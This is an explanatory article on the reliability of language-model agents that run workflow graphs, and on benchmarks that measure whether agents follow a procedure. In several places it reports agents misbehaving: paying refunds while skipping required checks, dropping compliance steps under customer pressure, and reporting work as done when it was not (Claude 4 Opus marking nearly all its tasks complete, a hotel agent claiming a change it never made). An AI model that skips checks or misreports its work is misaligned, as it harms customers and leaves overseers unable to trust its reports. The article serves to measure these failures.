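# Reliability and control of language-model agents that execute explicit workflow graphs

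## What a workflow graph is and who decides the next step

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over several steps. It might search a database, read the result, run a program and send an email. In many agents, the model chooses the next step after each one. Other agents follow a workflow graph, an explicit set of steps and permitted transitions, much like a flowchart, that a program can execute. A person may draw the graph, software may compile it from an organization's written procedure, or the model may write it as a script.

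The meaning of "agent" varies. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call a system a "workflow" if its model calls and tools follow predefined code paths, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process. They report that some of Anthropic's customers call both kinds agents. That wider sense is more convenient for comparing the two. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and self-directed models for tasks when the number of steps can't be predicted.

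### The parts of a graph

A node is one step of the graph. It can be a model call, a tool call, ordinary code, a nested workflow, or a pause to wait for a person. An edge is a permitted transition from one node to another, sometimes with a condition. State is the stored data that nodes read and write during a run. Control flow is the order in which steps run, including branches, loops and stopping. The runtime is the program that executes the graph. It starts each node, stores what the node returns and selects the next edge to follow.

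LangGraph, an open-source framework from LangChain, needs little more than that. In LangChain's *Graph API* documentation, a node is an ordinary function that receives the state and returns only the fields it changed. By default the new value overwrites the old one, but a developer can attach a "reducer" to a field, a function that combines the two values, for instance by appending to a list. A normal edge always leads to the same next node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the current state and returns the name of the node to run next. The run ends when no node has anything left to do, or when it exceeds a cap on the number of rounds (10,007 by default in current versions). *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same structure in frameworks with quite different interfaces, from LangGraph's Python code to the visual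 editors Flowise and Langflow.

A routing function in LangGraph can itself call a language model, so you can't tell from the existence of a graph whether code or a model decides the next step. That depends on the logic attached to the graph's edges.

### One refund, step by step

An invented kitchen equipment shop has a refund graph with seven nodes: read the request, look up the order, judge the request against policy, check the amount, ask a person for approval, issue the refund, and reply to the customer. Most edges lead to the next node in the list, but three nodes have two outgoing edges. After the policy judgement, an eligible request goes to the amount check and an ineligible one goes to the reply. The amount check sends anything above $200 to a person and everything else to the refund. If the person approves, the next step is the refund; otherwise, it is the reply.

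A customer writes that a coffee grinder, order 4471, arrived with a cracked hopper, and asks for the money back.

| Node | What runs | Added to the state | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Model call | order: 4471; complaint: cracked on arrival | Look up the order |
| Look up the order | Tool call | item: grinder; price: $240; delivered: 9 days ago | Judge against policy |
| Judge against policy | Model call | eligible: yes; rule: damaged goods, 30 days | Check the amount, because "eligible" is yes |
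| Check the amount | Ordinary code | approval needed: yes | Ask a person, because $240 is above $200 |
| Ask a person | Pause | approved: yes; approver: shift supervisor | Issue the refund, because "approved" is yes |
| Issue the refund | Tool call | refund number: R-118 | Write to the customer |
| Write to the customer | Model call, then code that sends the text | reply: text of the message | End |

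The state starts with only the customer's message. No node here overwrites an earlier field, so the state after any node is that message plus everything in the third column from the top through that node's row.

The model runs in three of the seven nodes and has one job in each. It never has access to the refund tool, but it affects the route more than the diagram suggests, because code picks the edge out of the policy node by reading the model's yes or no. If the model wrongly accepts a grinder that the customer dropped, the run follows a permitted path and issues the refund, and nobody would review it for amounts up to $200. The graph fixes the order of the steps, but the quality of the judgement depends on the model and its prompt.

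### The same refund with the procedure in the prompt

An agent can also handle the request without a graph. The shop puts the whole procedure in the model's prompt as numbered instructions and gives the model four tools: look up an order, ask a supervisor, issue a refund, and send a message. The surrounding program is a short loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives a complete example of such a loop for programming tasks. Before each model call, the program assembles a context from the instructions, the task and earlier tool results. The model selects the next tool, and the program runs it and stores the output. The loop stops when the model selects "finish".

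*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this reason-and-act loop, writes the choice of step as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where aₜ is the next action and cₜ is the context, made up of all observations and actions so far, (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The paper added written thoughts, which the model produces in addition to actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context and so affects later choices. The refund graph replaces the policy with an ordinary function: next node = f(current node, state). A person wrote f, and it always returns the same node for the same inputs.

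In both versions, a successful run follows the same steps in the same sequence. The model looks up the order, checks the price, asks the supervisor for approval, receives it, issues the refund, sends a message and finishes. The versions differ in where each decision is made.

| Decision | Refund graph | Procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before judging it? | Code (an edge) | Model |
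| Does a cracked hopper fall under the policy? | Model | Model |
| Is $240 more than $200? | Code | Model |
| Wait for a person? | Code (an edge into the pause) | Model, by calling the supervisor tool or leaving it alone |
| When can the refund tool run? | Only after the amount check, and after a yes if the amount is above $200 | On any turn, since the tool is available from the start |
| Is the task done? | Code | Model |

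The model now makes five of the six decisions. It may well get all five right, but nothing outside it ensures that it will. According to Chen and colleagues, an agent that organizes its work by free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step, or act before checking a precondition. Yao and colleagues saw looping in an early study. They labelled a sample of failed question-answering runs by hand and attributed 47% of the failures to reasoning errors, a class that includes runs in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They used Google's PaLM-540B, which is now several generations old, so the 47% is no guide to current rates. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that errors of this kind come from letting the model decide the next step, and that looping, branching and sequencing belong in code.

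Developers can also divide decisions between code and the model without a graph. For example, a developer could write the refund tool to reject any amount above $200 without an approval number. This would enforce the approval rule in code and leave the other decisions to the model.

### Three arrangements

The run from the prompt is model-directed execution, in which the model reads the procedure and chooses each next step. The run along the shop's graph is program-directed execution, in which code chooses the next step and calls the model only inside steps.

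The model can also write a script that a runtime then executes, as in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic describes the difference from turn-by-turn operation as a matter of "who holds the plan". Suppose a faulty batch of grinders brings the shop 300 refund requests overnight. The model could write a script that loops over the requests, starts a subagent (an agent with its own context, which a workflow starts to do one step) for each complaint, compares each price with $200, and puts the expensive cases on a list for the supervisor. The model still makes the control-flow decisions, but it makes them once, before the first request is processed, so every request goes through the same steps. A mistake such as leaving out the supervisor's list would also apply to all 300 requests, although a person who reads the script before it runs might notice it.

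Real systems nest these arrangements, so the answer to who decides the next step can differ at each level. Qi and colleagues give the example of an open-ended job, exploring code for security problems, that runs as one bounded piece of a larger program. The program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, while the model chooses what to do on each step. The shop could similarly turn its policy node into a small agent that opens the customer's photographs and past correspondence in any order, using up to ten tool calls. Code would still decide the outer route.

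### Template, realized graph and trace

The shop's design, the path one request takes through it, and the log of that request are three different things, and papers on agent workflows differ in which of them they try to improve. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 papers, frameworks and datasets, defines each one.

The template is the reusable design. Yue and colleagues write it as a tuple (V, E, Φ, Σ, A), where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of edges, Φ is the settings of each node (its prompt, model and tools), Σ is the routing policy, and A is the set of changes that a run may make to the structure. The shop's template has seven nodes, their edges, three prompts and the rules at the branches. A is empty because the shop allows no changes during a run.

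The realized graph is the structure that one run used. For the grinder, it has all seven nodes. A refund for a $60 kettle skips the step done by a person and uses six nodes, and a request that fails the policy test uses four.

The trace records what happened as a sequence of entries (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, cₜ), which give the state, the action, the resulting observation and the cost in tokens, tool calls, time or money. (Here c stands for cost, whereas Yao and colleagues used it for context.) If the payment service times out and the runtime calls it again, the trace contains two calls but the realized graph doesn't change. An auditor needs the trace to check whether somebody approved the $240, because the template shows only that somebody should have. The trace matters even more for the agent with the procedure in its prompt. That agent's template is little more than a loop, a model and four tools,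 so only the trace shows the order of the refund steps.

Yue and colleagues sort methods by when the structure becomes final. A template with branches and loops counts as static if somebody wrote them in advance; their example is the rule "if retrieval fails, retry once". The refund graph is static even though different requests take different paths through it, because its structure was final before deployment ("offline", in the survey's terms). The script for the 300 grinders became final just before its run ("pre-execution"). A system can also change its structure during the run ("in-execution"), for example by adding a step to contact the purchaser once the order record shows that the grinder was a gift. A graph also counts as dynamic if the system switches parts of it on or off for each request, even if it never gains a node.

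This timing determines when someone who has to vouch for the system can check the graph. One review before deployment can cover a static template. A graph that the system generates for each run needs a check each time, and edits made partway through need checking as the run proceeds. But Yue and colleagues point out that a static template can be brittle when the tools change or a request needs a branch that nobody anticipated.

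### Where the idea comes from

Workflow graphs are much older than language models. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth's *Process Charts* (1921), a paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls the process chart "a device for visualizing a process as a means of improving it". By the mid-1990s companies could buy software that executed such charts. Hollingsworth's *The Workflow Reference Model* describes the common design. At build time, somebody translates a business process into a definition that a computer can process. At run time, an engine interprets the definition, schedules the activities and calls on people or applications to do them. The terms "process definition", "process instance" and "audit data" in the *Terminology & Glossary* (1996) of the Workflow Management Coalition, the industry body for which Hollingsworth wrote, are close forerunners of template, realized graph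 and trace. The glossary also distinguishes "production" workflows, with most rules set in advance, from "ad-hoc" ones, whose rules can change during operation. Participants were normally human, though the glossary allows for machine resources "such as an intelligent agent".

Language-model agents began without a graph. Yao and colleagues gave their model one or two worked examples and let it choose its own actions in a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, where its success rate was 34 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, than that of systems built on imitation or reinforcement learning. Letting the model choose each action in a loop became the standard way to build an agent. Graph frameworks, including LangGraph in 2024, then brought back explicit transitions. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe this as a major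 practical shift towards systems in which developers specify the transitions and models make local decisions. According to *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), developers using these frameworks must still write code to supply the model's inputs, copy its results into the application's state and specify how its answer selects the next step. The paper proposes a programming language that expresses all of this in one notation.

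## Measuring how reliably an agent carries out a procedure

A low error rate per step can produce a high failure rate over a whole procedure. If every step succeeds with probability p, steps fail independently, and one failed step causes the run to fail, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete 90% of such runs correctly, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

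In theory, checking each step makes a run much more reliable. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one retry. The first attempt is right 95% of the time. In another 4% of cases (0.05 × 0.8), the checker catches an error, and 95% of those retries succeed, which adds 3.8 percentage points. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and a 20-step run succeeds about 79% of the time. The other 1.2% of steps still fail, mostly because the checker misses an error (1% of all steps).

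Real agents break the assumptions behind both figures, and the assumption about retries is probably the least realistic. A model that misread the refund policy once will often misread it again, because it gets the same prompt and the same complaint. If only half of the retries succeed, the step rate is 97% and the run rate is 54%. Checkers also raise false alarms. If the checker rejects 10% of correct outputs and the runtime accepts whatever the retry produces, the run rate is 71% and an average run needs 2.7 retries instead of 0.8. If the checker also inspects the retry, and a second rejection ends the run, the run rate drops to 55%.

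Step failures are correlated, because some requests are hard at every step and others are easy at every step. If half of the requests have a step success rate of 99% and the other half 91%, the average is 95%, and pⁿ (the average step success rate raised to the number of steps) predicts that 36% of 20-step runs will succeed. But 48% would succeed, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Agents can also recover from some errors, as when an agent looks up the wrong order, notices, and looks up the right one. So pⁿ is useful for showing how fast errors compound, but finding out how often a 20-step run succeeds requires running it many times.

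### Repeated runs and pass^k

The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes it from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but not a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't issue several and keep the best one.

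To estimate pass^k for one task, run the task n times, count the successes c, and compute

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 46.7%.

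Cubing an observed success rate of 80% gives 51.2%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. If the runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all three runs in any group of three succeed with probability p³. The share of three-run groups in which every run succeeds therefore also averages p³, so it is an unbiased estimator of pass^3. The cube of the observed rate has a higher average because a lucky sample raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For a task with a true success rate of 80%, pass^3 is 51.2%, but cubing the success rate observed in ten runs gives about 55% on average.

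A benchmark calculates pass^k for each task and then averages over tasks. The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete each task. For example, if two agents each have a success rate of 50%, one that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 50%, while one that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass^3 of 12.5%. The first agent is far easier to deploy, since its owner can send the tasks it always fails to a person.

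Kelly and colleagues tested 18 current models on 544 short questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions, and each question was asked six times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right in 97.8% of single attempts. If every question had been equally hard and the repeats independent, its pass^4, the probability of getting four out of four attempts right, would have been 0.978⁴, or about 91.5%. It was 97.5%, so the model tended to fail on the same few questions each time. Failures on different versions of a question were closer to independent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the probability of getting all 16 answers in a family right (four versions, four runs each) was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected from independent failures. The top five models were right in 96% to 98% of single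 attempts, but their probability of getting a whole family right was only 80.5% to 92.4%.

These questions require no tools or procedure, and the team kept only those that at least one model got wrong during writing, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how an agent would handle refunds. The difference between repeating a question and rewording it is more useful. Testing an agent with ten slightly different refund requests is likely to reveal more of the failures customers would meet than sending the same request ten times, which may mostly show how the agent handles that one request.

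Small samples also limit what a test can show. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 consecutive runs without a failure.

### Right answers from runs that skipped the checks

The measures above count only results. A procedure also prescribes steps, so three further measures cover the steps a run takes. Process adherence is the degree to which a run performed the prescribed steps, regardless of its final answer. Path consistency is how similar the sequences of steps are across repeated runs of the same task. Grounded success is a correct answer from a run that also followed the procedure closely enough to meet a stated threshold.

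Here are four runs the agent might produce in the earlier $240 grinder example, with the refund procedure in the model's prompt. In run A, the agent makes the four tool calls the procedure requires, in the right order.

| Run | Tool calls | Right outcome? | Required calls present | Grounded success, if all four calls must appear in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look up, ask, refund, message | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes |
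| B | Refund, message | Yes | 2 of 4 | No |
| C | Look up, refund, ask, message | Yes | 4 of 4 | No |
| D | Look up, message refusing the refund | No | 2 of 4 | No |

In run B, the agent took the order number from the customer's message and paid the refund without checking anything. The refund happens to be correct, because the policy covers the grinder and the supervisor would have agreed. The order records look the same after run B as after run A, but the agent would also have paid for a grinder bought three years ago.

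Runs C and D show that measured adherence depends on how it is defined. By a simple count of calls, C follows the procedure perfectly, even though the supervisor approved the refund after the money had been sent. In D, the model wrongly decided that the customer had caused the damage, then followed the procedure for an ineligible request. Its adherence is 50% against the correct route and 100% against the route for ineligible requests. The refund graph rules out B and C but permits D.

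The *AgentLTL* framework (2026) states procedural rules in temporal logic and checks traces against them. It calls runs like B "correct-but-ungrounded". Its benchmark found such runs, as well as loops and runs that stopped too early. Final-answer accuracy had revealed none of these problems. Most of the violations involved the order of tool calls, as in C.

Pressure from users can widen the gap between success and compliance. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that turns regulations into rules for checking full traces and reports success and compliance as separate rates. It simulates pressure from users, including appeals to authority, urgency and sympathy. Agents that kept succeeding under pressure often complied much less. This is roughly what one would expect if skipping a check is the quickest way to satisfy an insistent customer.

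### Consistency and robustness have lagged behind accuracy

The broadest study of how reliability has changed over time is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them:

- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
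- Robustness: its accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the request.
- Predictability: its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: it seldom breaks constraints, and the harm is small when it does.

The outcome-consistency metric averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. Eight successes in ten runs give 0.36, and five in ten give 0. Ten failures give a perfect 1, as do ten successes, because the metric measures only how predictable the result is. It is still not fully independent of accuracy, since an agent that approaches 100% success on every task must also approach perfect consistency.

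They measure path consistency in two ways. One compares how often each kind of action occurs in two runs, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's. Runs A and C of the refund contain the same four calls, so they score 1 on the first measure. Turning A into C takes two edits in a sequence of four, so they score 0.5 on the second.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times. They also tried five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that tools used.

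Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, so an agent that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Agents picked similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied the order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to reach a solution.

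The results for robustness are more mixed. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats so well that they had little room to improve, at least for the faults in this test. Their sensitivity to paraphrase varied a lot, and the latest models were only modestly better. A model can handle a timeout and still have trouble with "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription", which may be because a timeout is easier to recognize as a problem.

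Recent models break fewer constraints than earlier ones, and their confidence matches their success rates much better. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. On GAIA, however, the models got no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, the ability a system needs to pass doubtful cases to a person.

The ordering result matters most for workflow graphs, because a graph sets the order of steps instead of leaving it to the model. The study didn't test whether this helps, since it used one agent design for each benchmark, and in both the model chose its own next step. The 15 models also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable, so the newest models may be more consistent.

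### What models score when the procedure is in the prompt

Several benchmarks give a model a written procedure to carry out. Their pass rates are hard to compare because each benchmark defines a pass differently. Some score only the result.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these. Industry experts wrote standard operating procedures for 12 business domains, including patient intake, dangerous goods and content moderation, and the team, mostly at Amazon, turned them into 2,411 tasks. A run passes if its final output matches the stored answer. The team tested 11 models, including eight Claude models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Claude 4 Opus came first with an average of 72.4% in a reason-and-act loop (the paper's conclusion gives 73.8%). The median model reached 63.3% and the lowest 48.4%. The models all came out in 2025 or earlier, so the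 scores are out of date even though the paper is from August 2026.

Success rates varied widely between procedures, which the average doesn't show. The best combination of model and agent design got every patient intake task right but fewer than 60% of the tasks on vetting business customers. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3% in the same loop where Claude 4 Sonnet had scored 68.7%. Irrelevant tools also lowered the success rate. On a video annotation procedure that needed six tools, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 37% of tasks when it had only those six and on 20.8% when it had 20 others as well.

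An agent's own status reports can be misleading. Claude 4 Opus marked at least 99% of the tasks in every procedure as complete, but on content flagging, its answers in the reason-and-act loop were right 27% of the time.

Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *SOP-Maze*, test a narrower skill, which is finding the right branch in a complicated document. They built 397 tasks with 3,422 subtasks from real business data in 23 scenarios. Some of the procedures offer many options side by side, while others have long chains of conditions. Each prompt contains the objective, the procedure, the user's input and the required output format, and a program checks the answer against a JSON schema, a formal specification of the output. Because the model has no tools to call, a good score would not show whether it would take the right action after finding the branch.

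Artificial Analysis (2026) tested more recent models on enterprise tasks with real side effects. Its benchmark, released in July, spans 512 tools and 164 database tables and checks results with database queries. Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 50%, GPT-5.5 at 47% and GLM-5.2 at 43%. Newer models have come out since. The benchmark checks only outcomes, and a grounded success requires a correct outcome, so each model's grounded success rate on these tasks was at most its score and quite possibly lower.

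### Scores that include the path

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from Amazon's similarly named benchmark, gives agents 167 tools in seven customer service domains and has more than 900 test cases. Its first version, *AgentOrca* (2025), explains the scoring. A program with the rules in code runs alongside the agent. To pass, the agent must take no action whose conditions fail, leave the database in the same state as the program does, and perform the required checks before acting. The last requirement is needed because an agent might transfer money without looking at the balance and happen to be right, as in run B of the refund.

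The 2025 results are also out of date. On 663 tasks in the first version, GPT-4o passed 69.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2%, and the other models with full results between 31% and 44%. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only on the healthcare tasks because of the cost, and it passed 91.5% of them.

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures. As a baseline for testing other ways to present a procedure to a model, the study ran six models on SOPBench's banking tasks with the official text in the prompt. Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70.4% and GPT-4o mini 60.8%. The best official results on the same tasks were 82.4%, shared by o4-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. One of these three models scored 79.2% in the new setup, so the surrounding program alone can account for a difference of about three points, and Qwen3.7-Plus's lead over much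 older models is small.

Of the 125 tasks in that comparison, 86 call for a refusal, so an agent that refused everything would make the right decision 69% of the time. A score of 70% or 80% would mean very little without the checks on how the agent reached its decision.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of a model judge to check an agent's trace against a set of rules, so the same trace always gets the same grade. A rule might require the agent to call the inventory tool before it assigns someone to fetch an item, or forbid it from ever creating a purchase order for something in stock. The 285 tasks come from six manuals, including an airline cabin safety guide of 16,644 words, and each task has between three and six rules on average. Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on every task, and none reached very high compliance.

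MANTRA breaks down 10,895 failed checks, and in 76% of them the agent never made a call that the rule required. Weaker models also tended to change something before they had read anything. Qwen3.6, the best model in both the airline and retail tasks, never did so in either. The 76% seems at odds with AgentLTL's finding that most violations concern order, but part of the difference may come from how failures are classified. If a rule requires a lookup before a refund and the agent never does the lookup, the failure can be counted as an order violation or as a missing call, and MANTRA's 76% includes such cases.

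Tool calls are only part of a procedure, because staff also have to tell customers certain things. In the United States, a customer may report an error on a bank account by telephone, and a bank that wants written confirmation has to say so during the call and give the address to send it to. An agent can leave this out and still file the dispute correctly, so checking only its tool calls would not reveal the omission.

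The benchmark *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) includes requirements of this kind. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. A language model plays the customer. One program checks the outcome, another checks the order of events and the use of tools, and a second language model judges what the agent told the customer against a checklist. A run fails the process if it fails any item. A run that passes both outcome and process is therefore a grounded success with the threshold at 100%.

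| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| All 840 runs | 69.3% | 13.8% |

Four out of five runs with the right outcome broke at least one rule. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the right outcome equally often but differed in how often they followed the process. With 120 tasks per model, the differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for GLM-5.1's score of 21.7% runs from 15% to 30%, and only six of the 21 comparisons between models are statistically significant. Results varied even more between domains than between models. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 5.7% also followed the process.

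The gap between outcome and process results depends heavily on the language-model judge. Of the 466 runs that passed on outcome but failed on process, 329 failed only because the judge rejected them. If only the rules in code counted, 53% of all runs would pass instead of 13.8%. An expert reviewed 120 traces from GPT-5.4 mini and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The published precision and recall imply that the expert accepted 27 of the traces and the judge 33. The judge was thus somewhat more lenient than the expert on this sample, so excessive strictness is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the team had used the same traces to refine the judge, and the reviewers were software engineers who could not settle what the law requires.

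A stricter definition of "followed the procedure" can also exaggerate a difference that is hardly there. In the normal setup, the runtime submits a form once the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 was given the submission tools instead, its combined score fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. After Yu and colleagues removed the checks that concern only submission, the score was 18.3%.

Among the seven models in CXBENCH, the best score on outcomes was 77.5%, but the best score on outcome and process together was 21.7%. CXBENCH doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better, but readers can't infer a newer model's combined score from its outcome score alone.

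### Mock tools and faulty answer keys

Benchmarks usually replace real tools with stand-ins. SOP-Bench stores the inputs and outputs of every tool call in advance, and its tools return the stored values. This makes tests repeatable and inexpensive to run, but it also means that nothing times out, no record changes during a run, and no payment goes out twice. A deployed agent can therefore fail in ways the benchmark doesn't test. The score can also be too low, because an agent that takes a sensible but unforeseen route may request a value that wasn't stored.

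When tools keep their own state, a grader can check what the agent actually did. Microsoft gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent checks the booking and says that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A grader who reads only the conversation would pass this run. Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench runs each of 12 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks and inspects the stored data afterwards. This check would miss an agent that filled in the field without asking for the booking reference, unless the grader also looked at the trace.

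Faulty answer keys mostly lower scores. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Every model was significantly more accurate on those 26 than on the full set. The confidence measures improved most, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, as the formula would predict, since an agent whose correct answer is marked wrong in all five runs still counts as perfectly consistent.

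SOPBench has the same problem on a smaller scale. No run had ever succeeded on nine of its 134 banking tasks, which involve three kinds of request. Yu, Yin and colleagues traced the failures on two kinds to defects in the simulator, but found no proof that the third was impossible. They excluded all nine tasks. If the nine are counted as failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score falls from 70.4% to 65.7%, and no agent could score above 93.3%. Excluding every unsolved task is risky, though, because some may just be hard.

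A broken task also distorts pass^k. It fails in every run, so it can lower pass^1 by as much as it can lower pass^8. A steady agent will then appear unable to do a fixed set of tasks. The only way to distinguish broken tasks from tasks the agent cannot do is to read the traces of the tasks that always fail and check the answer key by hand.

Anand and colleagues tried to catch such errors before testing any agent. For each part of a manual, one set of model calls wrote the checks and another independently wrote a small formal model of the procedure. A solver then searched for sequences of up to 16 tool calls that passed the checks but violated the formal model, or that the formal model allowed but a single check rejected. Each conflict pointed to a mistake in either the checks or the formal model, and a language model proposed a repair. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 survived this process and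 a final inspection by the authors, who found no surviving task in which the checks and the formal model contained the same mistake. However, tasks whose rules are hard to formalize are more likely to drop out, and those could be the ones where agents also have the most trouble.

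## Choosing between model-directed and program-directed execution

Most of the agents in those benchmarks had the whole procedure in the prompt and chose each step themselves, and they often skipped checks or ran them too late. An obvious remedy is to let code choose the steps. Qi and colleagues argue for this whenever someone knows the steps in advance. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model that directs a run samples each control decision from a probability distribution. It samples what to do next, whether to repeat a step and when to stop, and any of these decisions can go wrong.
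2. The errors compound over a long run. A stronger model makes fewer errors per step, but it still makes some.
3. A programming language executes loops, branches and sequences exactly as written, however long the run is.
4. If a workflow has a known structure, people should therefore write that structure as code, and call the model only for work that needs judgement.

One example is an agent that must read eight web pages and write a report on them. If the model runs the loop itself, it might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or start writing before it has read every page. A three-line loop in code visits each page once.

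Qi and colleagues also base their argument on context size. A model that chooses every step needs the history of the run to track its progress, so its context grows with each step. In their design, a call's context contains only the calls that led to it and a short summary of each finished call. If A starts B, and B starts first C and then D, then D's context contains A, B and a summary of C, but none of C's intermediate work. They conclude that context grows with the depth of nesting instead of the number of steps. In a flat job, however, the parent's context still grows with the number of calls, because a parent that starts 300 calls collects 300 summaries.

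### How far the argument holds

The argument shows that a model can't guarantee the right sequence of steps, but not that errors are common. By the pⁿ estimate, a model that gets 99.99% of its control decisions right will make 50 of them without a mistake 99.5% of the time, which is good enough for many jobs. So the case for code depends on the model's error rate, which has to be measured for the task in question.

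Agents can also correct some of their errors, while a graph can return to an earlier step only if its designer included an edge for it. Qi and colleagues reply that the model also samples the decision to retry, so retries lower the error rate without bounding it. This is true, but the same applies to a model call inside a node, and it doesn't settle which arrangement makes fewer mistakes in practice.

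Code follows a graph exactly even when the graph is wrong. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, had a similar problem when they split a customer service procedure into fixed steps. The text put the test for escalation before the test for whether the case was resolved, and the model settled on escalation too early. In pilot runs, the fixed steps scored 14 percentage points below the same procedure in a prompt. A second model read the records of the failed steps and swapped the two tests in under a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points.

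Errors inside nodes remain too, such as a wrong policy judgement in the refund graph.

The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed graph can't include steps its designers didn't foresee. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason for building a reason-and-act agent instead, because the agent has to re-plan when customers correct what they said earlier or change their minds. The paper adds that experts who don't program can edit instructions in a prompt. Both points explain a design choice but aren't results of a comparison.

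Qi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They don't dispute that a model may do better when it directs brainstorming, or research with no known stages. Their design also lets a function call further functions depending on the model's answers, so it isn't a fixed pipeline.

The evidence that a changeable graph helps is weaker than it looks. *FlowSteer* (2026) trains a model to build a graph piece by piece from feedback. With GPT-4o mini running the nodes, it averaged 72.4 over twelve datasets, against 63.1 for one fixed graph and 63.5 for a choice among templates. But a version trained without its reward for control structures averaged only 64.2. Revising the graph therefore added about one point by itself, and the rest of the gain depended on how the model was trained to revise it.

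### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

Schabert and Peters compared model-directed and program-directed execution in 15,475 trials. They used 13 domains from SOP-Bench, Amazon's benchmark of business procedures, and four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

In one condition, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and chose its own steps. In the other, a server held the same text and released each step only after the model had carried out the previous one and reported the result in a structured form. The server fixed the order of the steps, but this setup was less than a full workflow graph because the server didn't choose between branches. The model still had to apply any condition a step contained.

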